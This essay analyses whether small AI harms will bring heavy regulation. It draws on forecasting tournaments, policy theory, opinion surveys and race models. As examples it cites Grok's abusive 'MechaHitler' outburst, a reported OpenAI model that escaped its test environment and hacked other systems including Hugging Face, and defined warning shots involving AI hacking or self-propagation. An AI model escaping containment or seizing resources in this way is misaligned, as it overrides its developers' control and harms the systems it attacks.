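# Do Small AI Harms Lead to Heavy Regulation? The Scrutiny and Incentives Hypotheses

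## The two predictions and where they come from

People who forecast the long-run danger from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how governments will respond when an AI system does limited damage. Some expect early damage to bring regulation strict enough to prevent anything much worse. Others expect commercial competition and rivalry between states to keep regulation weak or delay it. This disagreement affects how likely they think an existential catastrophe is, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization does not recover.

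In July 2025, after an untested update, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and for hours produced abuse, including graphic sexual threats against its own company's chief executive. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* recounts that the operator briefly took the chatbot down, then restored it, and that millions of people kept asking it factual questions. How should we expect governments to respond to such an episode, or to a worse one?

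The scrutiny hypothesis predicts that small-scale harms from AI will lead to heavy regulation, which will prevent much larger harms. A small-scale harm is real, visible damage far short of a global catastrophe, such as a single death or a costly cyberattack. Heavy regulation means binding, enforced rules that stop, delay or substantially change how companies build or sell a technology. The incentives hypothesis (in full, the commercial-and-geopolitical-incentives hypothesis) predicts that profit and rivalry between states will keep regulation too weak or too late despite the small-scale harms. Neither name is an established term in the forecasting literature.

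The scrutiny hypothesis fails if harms that the public plainly blames on AI keep accumulating while the states that host the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) adopt no binding rules, or adopt them and then let them lapse. The incentives hypothesis fails if, after damage well short of a catastrophe, those same states impose and keep rules that cost their own industry money or weaken its position against a rival. The absence of any catastrophe would be weaker evidence than it might seem, since regulation may have prevented one or the danger may never have existed.

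### The argument among forecasters

The disagreement took shape in studies that had AI specialists and superforecasters work on the same questions. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The background is a set of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015 (*Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Good Judgment Inc. officially awards the title, but usage varies a little. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) surveyed eight superforecasters, of whom seven held the company's designation and one had a comparable record without it.

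Researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Superforecasters and experts worked in teams, and each team wrote a rationale that summarized its members' arguments. Regulation was a minor theme in these rationales, raised as part of the question of whether humans would hand power to advanced AI. Forecasters with low estimates of the risk argued that regulation would reduce it, and those with high estimates argued that it would not. A member of one team imagined that the countries where most AI researchers want to live would pass laws to steer research in safer directions. Another team reported that its optimists mostly thought "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk", which is close to the scrutiny hypothesis. Some others on that team feared that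 the drive of people, nations and corporations to profit in the short term would make dangerous AI more likely.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" domain experts. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. In its summary, FRI lists four key drivers of that gap, including how adequately each group expects society to respond to dangers from advanced AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) sets out the arguments on this point in an appendix, under the heading "Responses will be in/adequate", and quotes participants under pseudonyms.

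The skeptics' case starts with the attention people pay to AI. Kim wrote of governments that "they are paying attention, and they do care", and expected everyone to care more as AI becomes more powerful. James compared humanity to an immune system: "something bad is going to trigger humans to do something about it". A harmful act by an AI would not be enough to raise his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because he expected people to respond by correcting the problem.

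The appendix also lists the claim that governments are usually effective at regulation, and supports it with a remark that FRI's moderator made on a call with a participant. The moderator thought that regulators had slowed progress on self-driving cars, and predicted that if warning shots came, "there is going to be a real clamp down". A warning shot is a small-scale harm that reveals a danger of the same kind as a much larger one. This remark is the appendix's most direct statement of the scrutiny hypothesis, but because it came from the moderator, it is poor evidence of what the skeptics believed.

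James added a complication that Rosenberg and colleagues call the warning paradox. The more people worry about AI, the more likely a serious response becomes. His low estimate depended partly on safety researchers' high estimates, so he would have less reason to be calm if everyone else were calm too.

The concerned participants did not deny that governments react. Riley's complaint was that "regulation usually happens years after the first problems arise." Riley also argued that widespread awareness of the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change had not produced an adequate response, but granted that efforts against nuclear proliferation had some effect. Vincent expected incentives to favour systems that act with less human supervision, and expected models to spread quickly to less responsible actors.

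Riley stated the incentive argument most precisely. A company that sees a small chance, x%, of being the one to cause a catastrophe and a much larger chance of gaining great wealth will be inclined to go ahead, because it keeps the reward while everyone bears the risk. Riley added the condition "assuming there is no coordinated attempt to solve the coordination failure", and heavy regulation would be such an attempt. The argument therefore explains why companies would not stop by themselves, but leaves open whether a government would stop them.

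The concerned also thought regulation would help. All 11 indicated that a "yes" on the study's question about AI regulation would make them less worried, as did six of the 11 skeptics. The other five skeptics would not change their estimates. Someone who already expected that regulation would have little reason to become less worried when it happened.

The appendix records arguments from a handful of people. Riley supplies most of the quotations on the concerned side. Both sides cite single historical examples, and neither counts the cases in which governments did or did not act.

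Later writing on AI policy includes views similar to both hypotheses. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. This is partly because "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already exist for highly consequential tasks, according to a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply. These limits often come from regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. This view goes beyond the scrutiny hypothesis in one respect, since the limits apply before AI does any damage. The AI Futures Project answered with the Grok episode, which shows how little stood between an untested update and the public but is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because a chatbot on a social network is very different from a medical device. Closer to the incentives hypothesis, Centre for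 Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* warns that market incentives and geopolitical rivalry encourage "superficial shortcuts" where AI needs scalable safeguards.

### Five links in the scrutiny hypothesis

The scrutiny hypothesis is a chain of claims, and all of them have to hold:

1. Occurrence: an AI system does small-scale harm before any catastrophe.
2. Attribution: people notice the harm and blame it on AI.
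3. Binding rules: governments respond with rules that companies must obey.
4. Fit: the rules address the larger danger as well as the harm that prompted them.
5. Durability: the rules last as long as the danger does.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each of the five links 80% gets about 33% for the chain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328).

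Multiplying probabilities in this way can give too low a result. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, describes this worry, which some call the multi-stage fallacy. People may estimate a later step without assuming that the earlier ones happened, or may avoid extreme probabilities. The warning applies here because the links are unlikely to be independent. An accident that everybody blames on AI, for example, also makes binding rules more likely.

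Joe Carlsmith divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises, and superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for each. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that advanced AI will arrive, that there will be strong incentives to build it and that it will be hard to align with human intentions. They disagreed with him mainly in thinking its failures less likely to do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars and go on to disempower humanity. They may have expected society to correct such failures, but doubts about what an AI could physically do would also explain the pattern.

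Defenders of the incentives hypothesis can accept that small-scale harms will occur, since companies in a race hurry, which makes such harms more likely. Doubts about whether these harms will occur come from the speed of progress. One tournament team warned that there may not be many chances if the first attempt at safety fails. A very capable system might pass through the stage of serious but correctable damage too quickly for anyone to learn from it.

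Incentives can work against every link from attribution onwards. A company can blame a careless user or a bad data source, and a state can keep a military accident secret. Legislators who accept that AI was at fault may still avoid binding rules for fear of helping a foreign rival. When they do write rules, industry has reason to push for ones that are cheap to follow and leave the most profitable research alone. Durability is also at risk, because an agency can lose its budget or a law can gain exemptions once public attention moves on.

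The two hypotheses can also both be partly right. Suppose the Grok episode had led to a strict, enforced law on hateful chatbot output. The case would then have met the scrutiny hypothesis's requirements of attribution and binding rules. But that law would do nothing about a system that breaks into computers or copies itself out of its developer's control, and the competition to build more capable systems would continue much as before.

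### The terms at their edges

Grok's outburst is at or below the lower limit of small-scale harm. It was public and offensive, but it killed nobody, and the AI Futures Project reports no large financial loss. The upper limit is harder to set. Carlsmith's threshold for a high-impact failure is a trillion dollars of damage. Few people would call that small, though it is far below what the 2022 tournament counted as a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Harms of that size are also a poor test of the two hypotheses, because even someone who puts great weight on incentives would expect governments to act after one.

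The withdrawal of Grok changed a product quickly, but it was an operator's decision and bound nobody else, so it clearly doesn't count as heavy regulation. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is harder to classify. It is binding and puts strict requirements on high-risk systems, but it counts as heavy only to the extent that authorities enforce it and developers build or sell differently as a result. Even then, it would support the scrutiny hypothesis only if harms from AI had helped bring it about.

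McCaslin and colleagues wrote measurable definitions of two warning shots, and both are borderline. Their "power-seeking behavior warning shot" occurs if developers must try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after behaviour such as hacking, self-propagation or acquiring significant resources. Such an event would reveal the right kind of danger, but the developer might be the only victim, and the public might never hear of it.

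Their "administrative disempowerment warning shot" would have many victims. It occurs, for instance, if AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets for over a year in a way that affects at least 1% of the population. But a government could use AI to do either on purpose, and the event would then be evidence more about that government than about AI escaping human control. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* makes the general point that short-run events help in judging long-run risks only if they are actual precursors of those risks.

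### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of politics and competition can explain why a link might hold or break, and under what conditions, but not how often it does. Estimating that requires the history of earlier technologies, which includes harms, the rules that followed and the years in between, and is long enough to show whether the rules lasted. However, a technology that no state considered decisive for its power is a weak guide to one that several states do consider decisive, and people remember disasters that led to laws better than those that didn't.

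The record of AI harms since 2018 avoids the problem of resemblance, but it is short. It can show whether people blame AI for a harm and whether legislators act on that blame. It offers only early signs about durability, and it allows us to assess fit only by comparing the text of a rule with a danger that has not yet materialized.

Structured forecasts can cover the whole chain at once, including the catastrophe at its end, but they record only what forecasters expect. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which weighs superforecasting against efforts to raise awareness of systemic risk, concedes that it is unclear how much superforecasting methods can improve probability judgments of rare, high-impact events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is harsher and treats such figures as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The objection is strongest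 against estimates of extinction. Questions about the next few years are closer to the ones on which superforecasters earned their reputation, and most of the near-term questions in the 2023 study will have answers by 2030.

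## Why small harms might bring heavy regulation

Most harms never lead to a law. When one does, somebody has usually written the proposal beforehand and a politician has found a reason to support it. Political scientists have studied this process closely, mainly in the United States. Their theories explain how the scrutiny hypothesis could be true, and also how an AI harm could lead to no regulation.

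### From a harm to a law

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should solve, perhaps because a statistic worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, often for years, and the ones that look workable, affordable and acceptable survive. The politics stream consists of the national mood, election results and pressure from organized interests.

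A law becomes likely when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or a change of government can open one. Someone persistent and well connected then attaches a waiting proposal to the new problem and finds political backing. But windows soon close. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, the event may drop out of the news, or nobody may have a usable proposal ready.

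The rule that follows a harm is therefore often older than the harm, and its content depends on what specialists had ready. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report on American focus groups, gives an idea of what is waiting in the case of AI. The firm tried out six measures:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
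- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for the states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

An alarming incident could help any of these become law. Some, such as the data-center measure, would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control.

Kingdon doubted that a disaster alone could carry a subject to the top of the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tested this more closely by studying how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come), that affects a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of at practically the same time. An event's effect depended heavily on whether an organized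 group was ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them.

Many AI harms fit Birkland's definition badly. A hiring program that rejects good candidates does its damage slowly, and the people it harms may never find out. Job losses can also build up over years. An AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) that breaks into a company's computers fits much better, if the public hears about it.

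Some groups could use such an event. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports that the campaign group ControlAI, with three staff, persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. According to Birkland's account, such preparation matters as much as the event. Industry also prepares, and can use the same few weeks to argue for weaker measures.

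### How attention fades or snowballs

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of why windows close in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), which describes an issue-attention cycle. At first, specialists worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them confident that society can fix the problem. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, their interest declines, and another issue takes its place. Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many others, and are no longer exciting to watch.

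AI meets the first two conditions for now, because a chatbot that harms a few of its users is convenient for the rest. Public concern also shows signs of fading. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about it more. The essay also considers the objection that COVID-19 was an enormous warning about pandemics but produced little lasting reform. It responds that a virus retreats, while society's exposure to AI keeps growing. If so, new harms could restart the cycle each time concern fades.

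Downs also noticed that agencies and programs created during the period of alarm often outlive it. Fading attention is therefore more dangerous to a bill than to a law that has already passed. If a legislature needs three years to agree on a bill, the public pressure may be gone by the second year, but if it acts within months, the agency it creates can keep working after the public has lost interest.

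Attention to a danger can also draw more attention, as Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999). People judge a danger as more likely when examples come easily to mind. Each person who voices alarm gives others an example and a reason to believe the danger is real, and once alarm is common, doubters keep quiet to protect their reputations. Activists, journalists or companies can start such a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that cascades sometimes do good, but they worried that cascades lead governments to regulate small risks at great expense, and they proposed safeguards.

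Kuran and Sunstein worried that cascades lead to excessive regulation, and the scrutiny hypothesis relies on a similar effect. If an AI system does modest damage and a far more dangerous one is coming, a rule that looks excessive for the first may be about right for the second. But a cascade magnifies whatever is vivid, and the vivid part of an incident may have little to do with the larger danger. Fear of losing a technological race could also spread through a cascade and make it awkward for politicians to ask for caution.

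### Dread, unfamiliarity and AI

Some dangers alarm people much more easily than others, and the number of deaths explains this poorly. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence in "Perception of Risk" (1987). When he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many characteristics, the ratings varied mainly along two scales. The first is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and that impose their risks on people who don't get the benefits. The second is how unknown a hazard is, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects.

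Dread predicted demand for regulation better than unfamiliarity did. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted strict rules to reduce it. Unfamiliarity mattered more for how people interpreted accidents. Slovic argued that a train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the affected families, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a signal that worse will follow. This signal value is the main psychological basis for the scrutiny hypothesis, since it explains how a response could be much larger than the harm that prompted it.

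Alarm can also spread between technologies. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which draws on survey data from the Pew Research Center, notes that people who feel threatened by one technological hazard tend to feel threatened by other hazards too. Research in Slovic's tradition attributes this to traits the hazards share, such as novelty and dread. An incident with one AI product might therefore raise demand for rules on others.

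Recent British surveys offer indirect evidence of where AI stands on the two scales. On dread, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people worry about AI's economic impact, half expect that impact to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expect civil unrest. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that the general-public sample was 2,000 people aged 16 and over. These are serious worries, but a feared recession is much less extreme than the sudden mass death that puts nuclear accidents at the top of Slovic's dread scale.

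AI is also becoming familiar. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* draws on a survey of 3,727 British adults in May and June 2025. Half had used AI tools in the previous year and 26% used them every week, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, which adds that regular users were more trusting and optimistic. Using AI may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may be quicker to try it. If use does build trust, ordinary chatbot accidents will lose signal value as adoption grows, and the public will come to treat them like car crashes.

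Different AI incidents belong at different positions on the scales, though. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails every day may not know that AI agents can break into computer networks. An accident with a familiar product probably carries a weak signal, while a break-in by agents is new and hard to understand. Slovic's account therefore predicts the strongest reaction to the incidents that most resemble a loss of control, which supports the scrutiny hypothesis.

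### What AI harms do to public opinion

Direct evidence on how people react to AI harms is recent. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, reported a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different AI harms, and the Lab measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the most motivating harm, so a score of 14 probably does not mean that 14% of people would act.

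Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Participants were also more willing to act over harms that were already happening and harms to other people, especially people they felt responsible for. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which shows they were willing to do more than answer survey questions. But some of them would presumably have signed without reading anything, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect of the reading.

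Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people respond least to extinction, the harm that most worries the concerned forecasters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Jobs came near the top in this study but in the middle in the other study.

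However, talk of catastrophe doesn't seem to make people worry less about other harms. The same essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

All of these experiments used descriptions of harms, most of them general or hypothetical. The closest thing to a test of a real warning shot happened partly by accident. In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged of an OpenAI model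 that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident.

The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect. Participants who would earlier have dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident. This fits Slovic's idea of signal value, but the evidence is weak. The second script also included an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction and left out an argument that had not persuaded people in the first round, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Focus groups are also too small to show how a whole population would react, and participants give a carefully written account more attention than they would give a headline.

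Participants in the first round had already supported the six policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which matters just as much for the scrutiny hypothesis. The account of the break-in made the larger danger believable to people who already wanted rules. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them competently.

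### Wide support and low priority

Polls suggest that people in the US and UK already want AI rules, yet they have few. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll showing that, by late 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The essay also reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and that only 15% think there is enough regulation now. More specific rules are popular too. In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a nationally representative survey of 2,774 British adults, 67% wanted tighter restrictions on children's use of AI.

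Skeptics of public pressure reasonably reply that it's easy to agree with a pollster, and that politicians can safely ignore a view that doesn't change anybody's vote. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found support for this in "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), a study of 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the preferences of wealthy citizens and organized interests, those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

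The second figure can be read as evidence for either side. A 43% chance is still substantial, and it is higher than the roughly 30% for narrow majorities. The 43% figure also averages over issues that most voters never noticed, while the scrutiny hypothesis is about what happens after a harm they do notice. In Kingdon's terms, the polls describe a favorable national mood, which can last for years without producing a law. An incident adds urgency and a deadline. The essay similarly argues that money wins political fights unless the public is paying attention, in which case votes do. It concedes that public pressure often fails to produce regulation, as with American gun control, but expects AI to be different because concern about it crosses party lines. The focus groups offer some support for that, but parties can take sides quickly once an issue becomes important to them.

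I would not expect all AI harms to draw equally loud complaints, either. The largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a planned data center in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

Voters who object to water use, electricity bills and noise can pressure a politician to act, but the resulting law will probably be about those complaints. High priority therefore helps more with getting binding rules than with getting rules that fit the larger danger.

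### The immune-system argument

Many of the questions proposed in the 2023 study asked whether an AI would do something bad by 2030, on the assumption that this would make something much worse more likely later. James, a skeptic, expected humanity to respond to such a harm like an immune system. In the notes that Rosenberg and colleagues published, he said people would act as the antibodies and killer T-cells, and would have AI systems to search for misaligned ones.

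Let d be the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody responded to early harms, and r the probability that a response would prevent it. The risk of catastrophe is then d × (1 − r). Suppose someone starts with d at 2% and r at 50%, for a risk of 1%. After a serious incident, they decide AI is more dangerous than they thought and double d to 4%. If they also raise r to 75%, the risk is still 1%. If they raise r only to 60%, the risk goes up to 1.6%. James is right that harm alone need not raise the estimated risk, but only if the chance of a failed response falls as fast as the danger rises.

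For that to happen, early harms must be survivable and people must notice them. It is encouraging that the break-in at Hugging Face was alarming but far from catastrophic, and less encouraging that most of the focus-group participants had never heard of it. Officials and specialists can act on an incident the public has missed, but they lack the public pressure that would make their proposals a priority.

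The defense must also be strong enough and arrive in time. Kingdon's and Birkland's work makes this plausible where proposals and organized supporters are ready, but does not guarantee it. Blake, another skeptic in the study, suggested judging the response by what happens after the first incident. He thought a limited warning shot could lower the risk "if it raised enough of an alarm", but he would worry more if harms continued unabated or escalated.

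Immunity is also specific, so antibodies against one disease may be useless against another. The public reacts most strongly to harms involving children, jobs and the environment, and rules on these would protect against a loss of control only where they require measures that also guard against it, such as compulsory testing or incident reports. This is the weakest part of the argument. Slovic's concept of signal value is the most promising way to repair it, because people who see an accident as a sign of something worse may demand protection from the worse thing too.

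Finally, the defense has to last. Downs gives reasons to expect that agencies will survive but the attention behind them will fade. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Their reason for lowering their estimates would weaken if that attention faded.

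Most of James's fellow skeptics did not share his conclusion. On one version of a question about escalating warning shots, eight of the 11 said that a "yes" would make them more worried, two said less worried, and one said it would not change their estimate. The concerned group was closer to James. Of the seven who answered, four would become less worried and three more worried. People who already believe that AI is dangerous learn little about d from a warning shot, so they mainly learn that a response has become more likely.

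The analogy also leaves out competition. Unlike the cells of an immune system, which belong to one body, companies and states can gain by holding back while others fight a threat. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried, for instance, that the United States would regulate itself while nothing restrained China, and most of them favored a binding international agreement.

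## Why competition might outweigh small harms

Companies can lose money when a government restricts what they sell, and governments fear that restricting their own companies will help a foreign rival. Either pressure could stop a small-scale harm from leading to heavy regulation, but the remedies differ. A government can end reckless competition between companies on its own territory by applying the same rule to all of them, but it can't apply that rule to companies in a rival state unless the rival agrees.

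### Organized companies and scattered victims

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule would cost five AI developers $1 billion each and save 100 million people $100 each. The public would gain $10 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each developer has reason to spend millions on stopping the rule, while no citizen would spend more than $100 to support it. Most would spend nothing, because one person's contribution makes no difference and everyone gets the benefit whether or not they contributed.

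George Stigler went further in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keep out new competitors. Politicians supply the rules in return for votes and money. His evidence included the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, which were looser where many farmers owned trucks and where trucks competed less with railroads. If Stigler is right, a harm from AI might well lead to a law, but the established companies would have a large say in what it required.

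AI companies have begun to spend heavily on politics. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on US federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. That is a lot for an election campaign, but only about 0.1% of a year's private investment in American AI, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) puts at $109 billion for 2024.

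Spending does not prove influence, and a well-known weakness of Olson's logic is that it predicts laws against pollution or unsafe products should hardly ever pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that such laws do pass when somebody mobilizes the public, often with the help of a scandal. An accident can also create victims with a large stake. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot may campaign for years without calculating whether the effort is worthwhile. The commercial mechanism is therefore weakest just after a shocking harm and regains strength later, when officials write the detailed rules and few people except the companies' lawyers are watching.

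### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Rules written under such pressure may do worse than fail. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer first brings the system to a safety level b₀. The specialist then raises it to b₁, and the two companies share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, with an equal split, their profits are:

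- developer: ½b₁ − b₀²
- specialist: ½b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety because the law will force the specialist to provide all of it. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than before. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005, though the specialist still does better than if it left the market.

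The drop in safety can be larger. With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 leaves the product at the legal minimum, below the level it would reach without a law. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Stronger rules on both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies need the law to make this commitment credible, because once the developer had paid for its part, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised.

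Among other simplifications, the model assumes that customers pay for safety, that the developer has no competitors, and that nobody outside the two companies suffers when a product fails. The result about profits would probably not hold if most of the damage fell on bystanders. Still, the model suggests a motive to look for after an accident. If a medical chatbot harms patients, legislators may find it natural to regulate the company that sold it to hospitals, and the developer of the underlying AI model has a financial reason to encourage them.

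### The fear of losing a lead

Rivalry between countries gives companies a better argument against regulation than their own profits. Abiri documents that American politicians of both parties describe AI as a race with China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said America would win through innovation, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. That year, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI because he considered its requirements a threat to American leadership. Companies made similar arguments to the government. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

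China's leaders also speak of AI as a contest between great powers. China's July 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft, and Abiri cites scholars who attribute such leniency to competition. But the final rules kept security assessments and strict controls on political content. There is less evidence about motives in China because officials deliberate in private.

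People who fear falling behind China may respond to evidence of AI's dangers by wanting faster development, whereas the scrutiny hypothesis assumes that such evidence increases demand for restraint. In 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two or three years. He also argued that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. Someone who accepts both claims may respond to an AI accident by trying to reach the next, more dangerous stage before China does.

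Agreements between states could remove the dilemma, but so far they have required little of their signatories. Abiri notes that the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in 2023, was to meet again.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this fear into a race model, a game-theoretic model in which teams (companies or states) gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

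A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, no matter who causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. A would like to be completely safe, but then its score would be −0.2, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.8. A therefore has to weigh safety against the risk of losing to B.

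If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3. B can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.3, and winning this way is worth almost 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to B, so B will cut its precautions and win. If A instead chooses a safety level of 0.4, it scores 0.4. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth slightly less than 0.2, while letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. B no longer gains by cutting its precautions, so A wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

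In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the winner's safety is 0.4. A close race between bitter rivals is the most dangerous, and complete safety requires a lead at least as large as the enmity.

More competitors also raise the risk of disaster when every team knows the others' capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity stays at 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

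### What a small disaster would change

The teams in this model already know how dangerous their shortcuts are, so they would learn nothing from a small disaster. To see what a warning could do, suppose A and B start out too optimistic. They believe a project with no precautions would cause a disaster half the time, when in fact it always would.

B now thinks that cutting corners carries little risk and is willing to drop all its precautions. A can stay ahead only with a safety level just under 0.2, so the true chance of disaster is about 80%. Then both teams learn the real risk from a small accident. B becomes less willing to gamble, so A can raise its safety level to 0.4 and still stay ahead, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The warning helps, but disaster is still more likely than not, even though both teams fully understand the danger.

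Besides changing their estimates of the risk, an accident could change their enmity or A's lead. If it frightened them into trusting each other more and enmity fell to 0.25, A's safety would rise to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would drop to 20%. If each blamed the other and enmity rose to 1, safety would fall back to 0.2, erasing the benefit of the warning. The same would happen if the accident forced A to suspend its work and cut its lead from 0.2 to 0.1, because slowing only the leader can make the race closer and so more dangerous.

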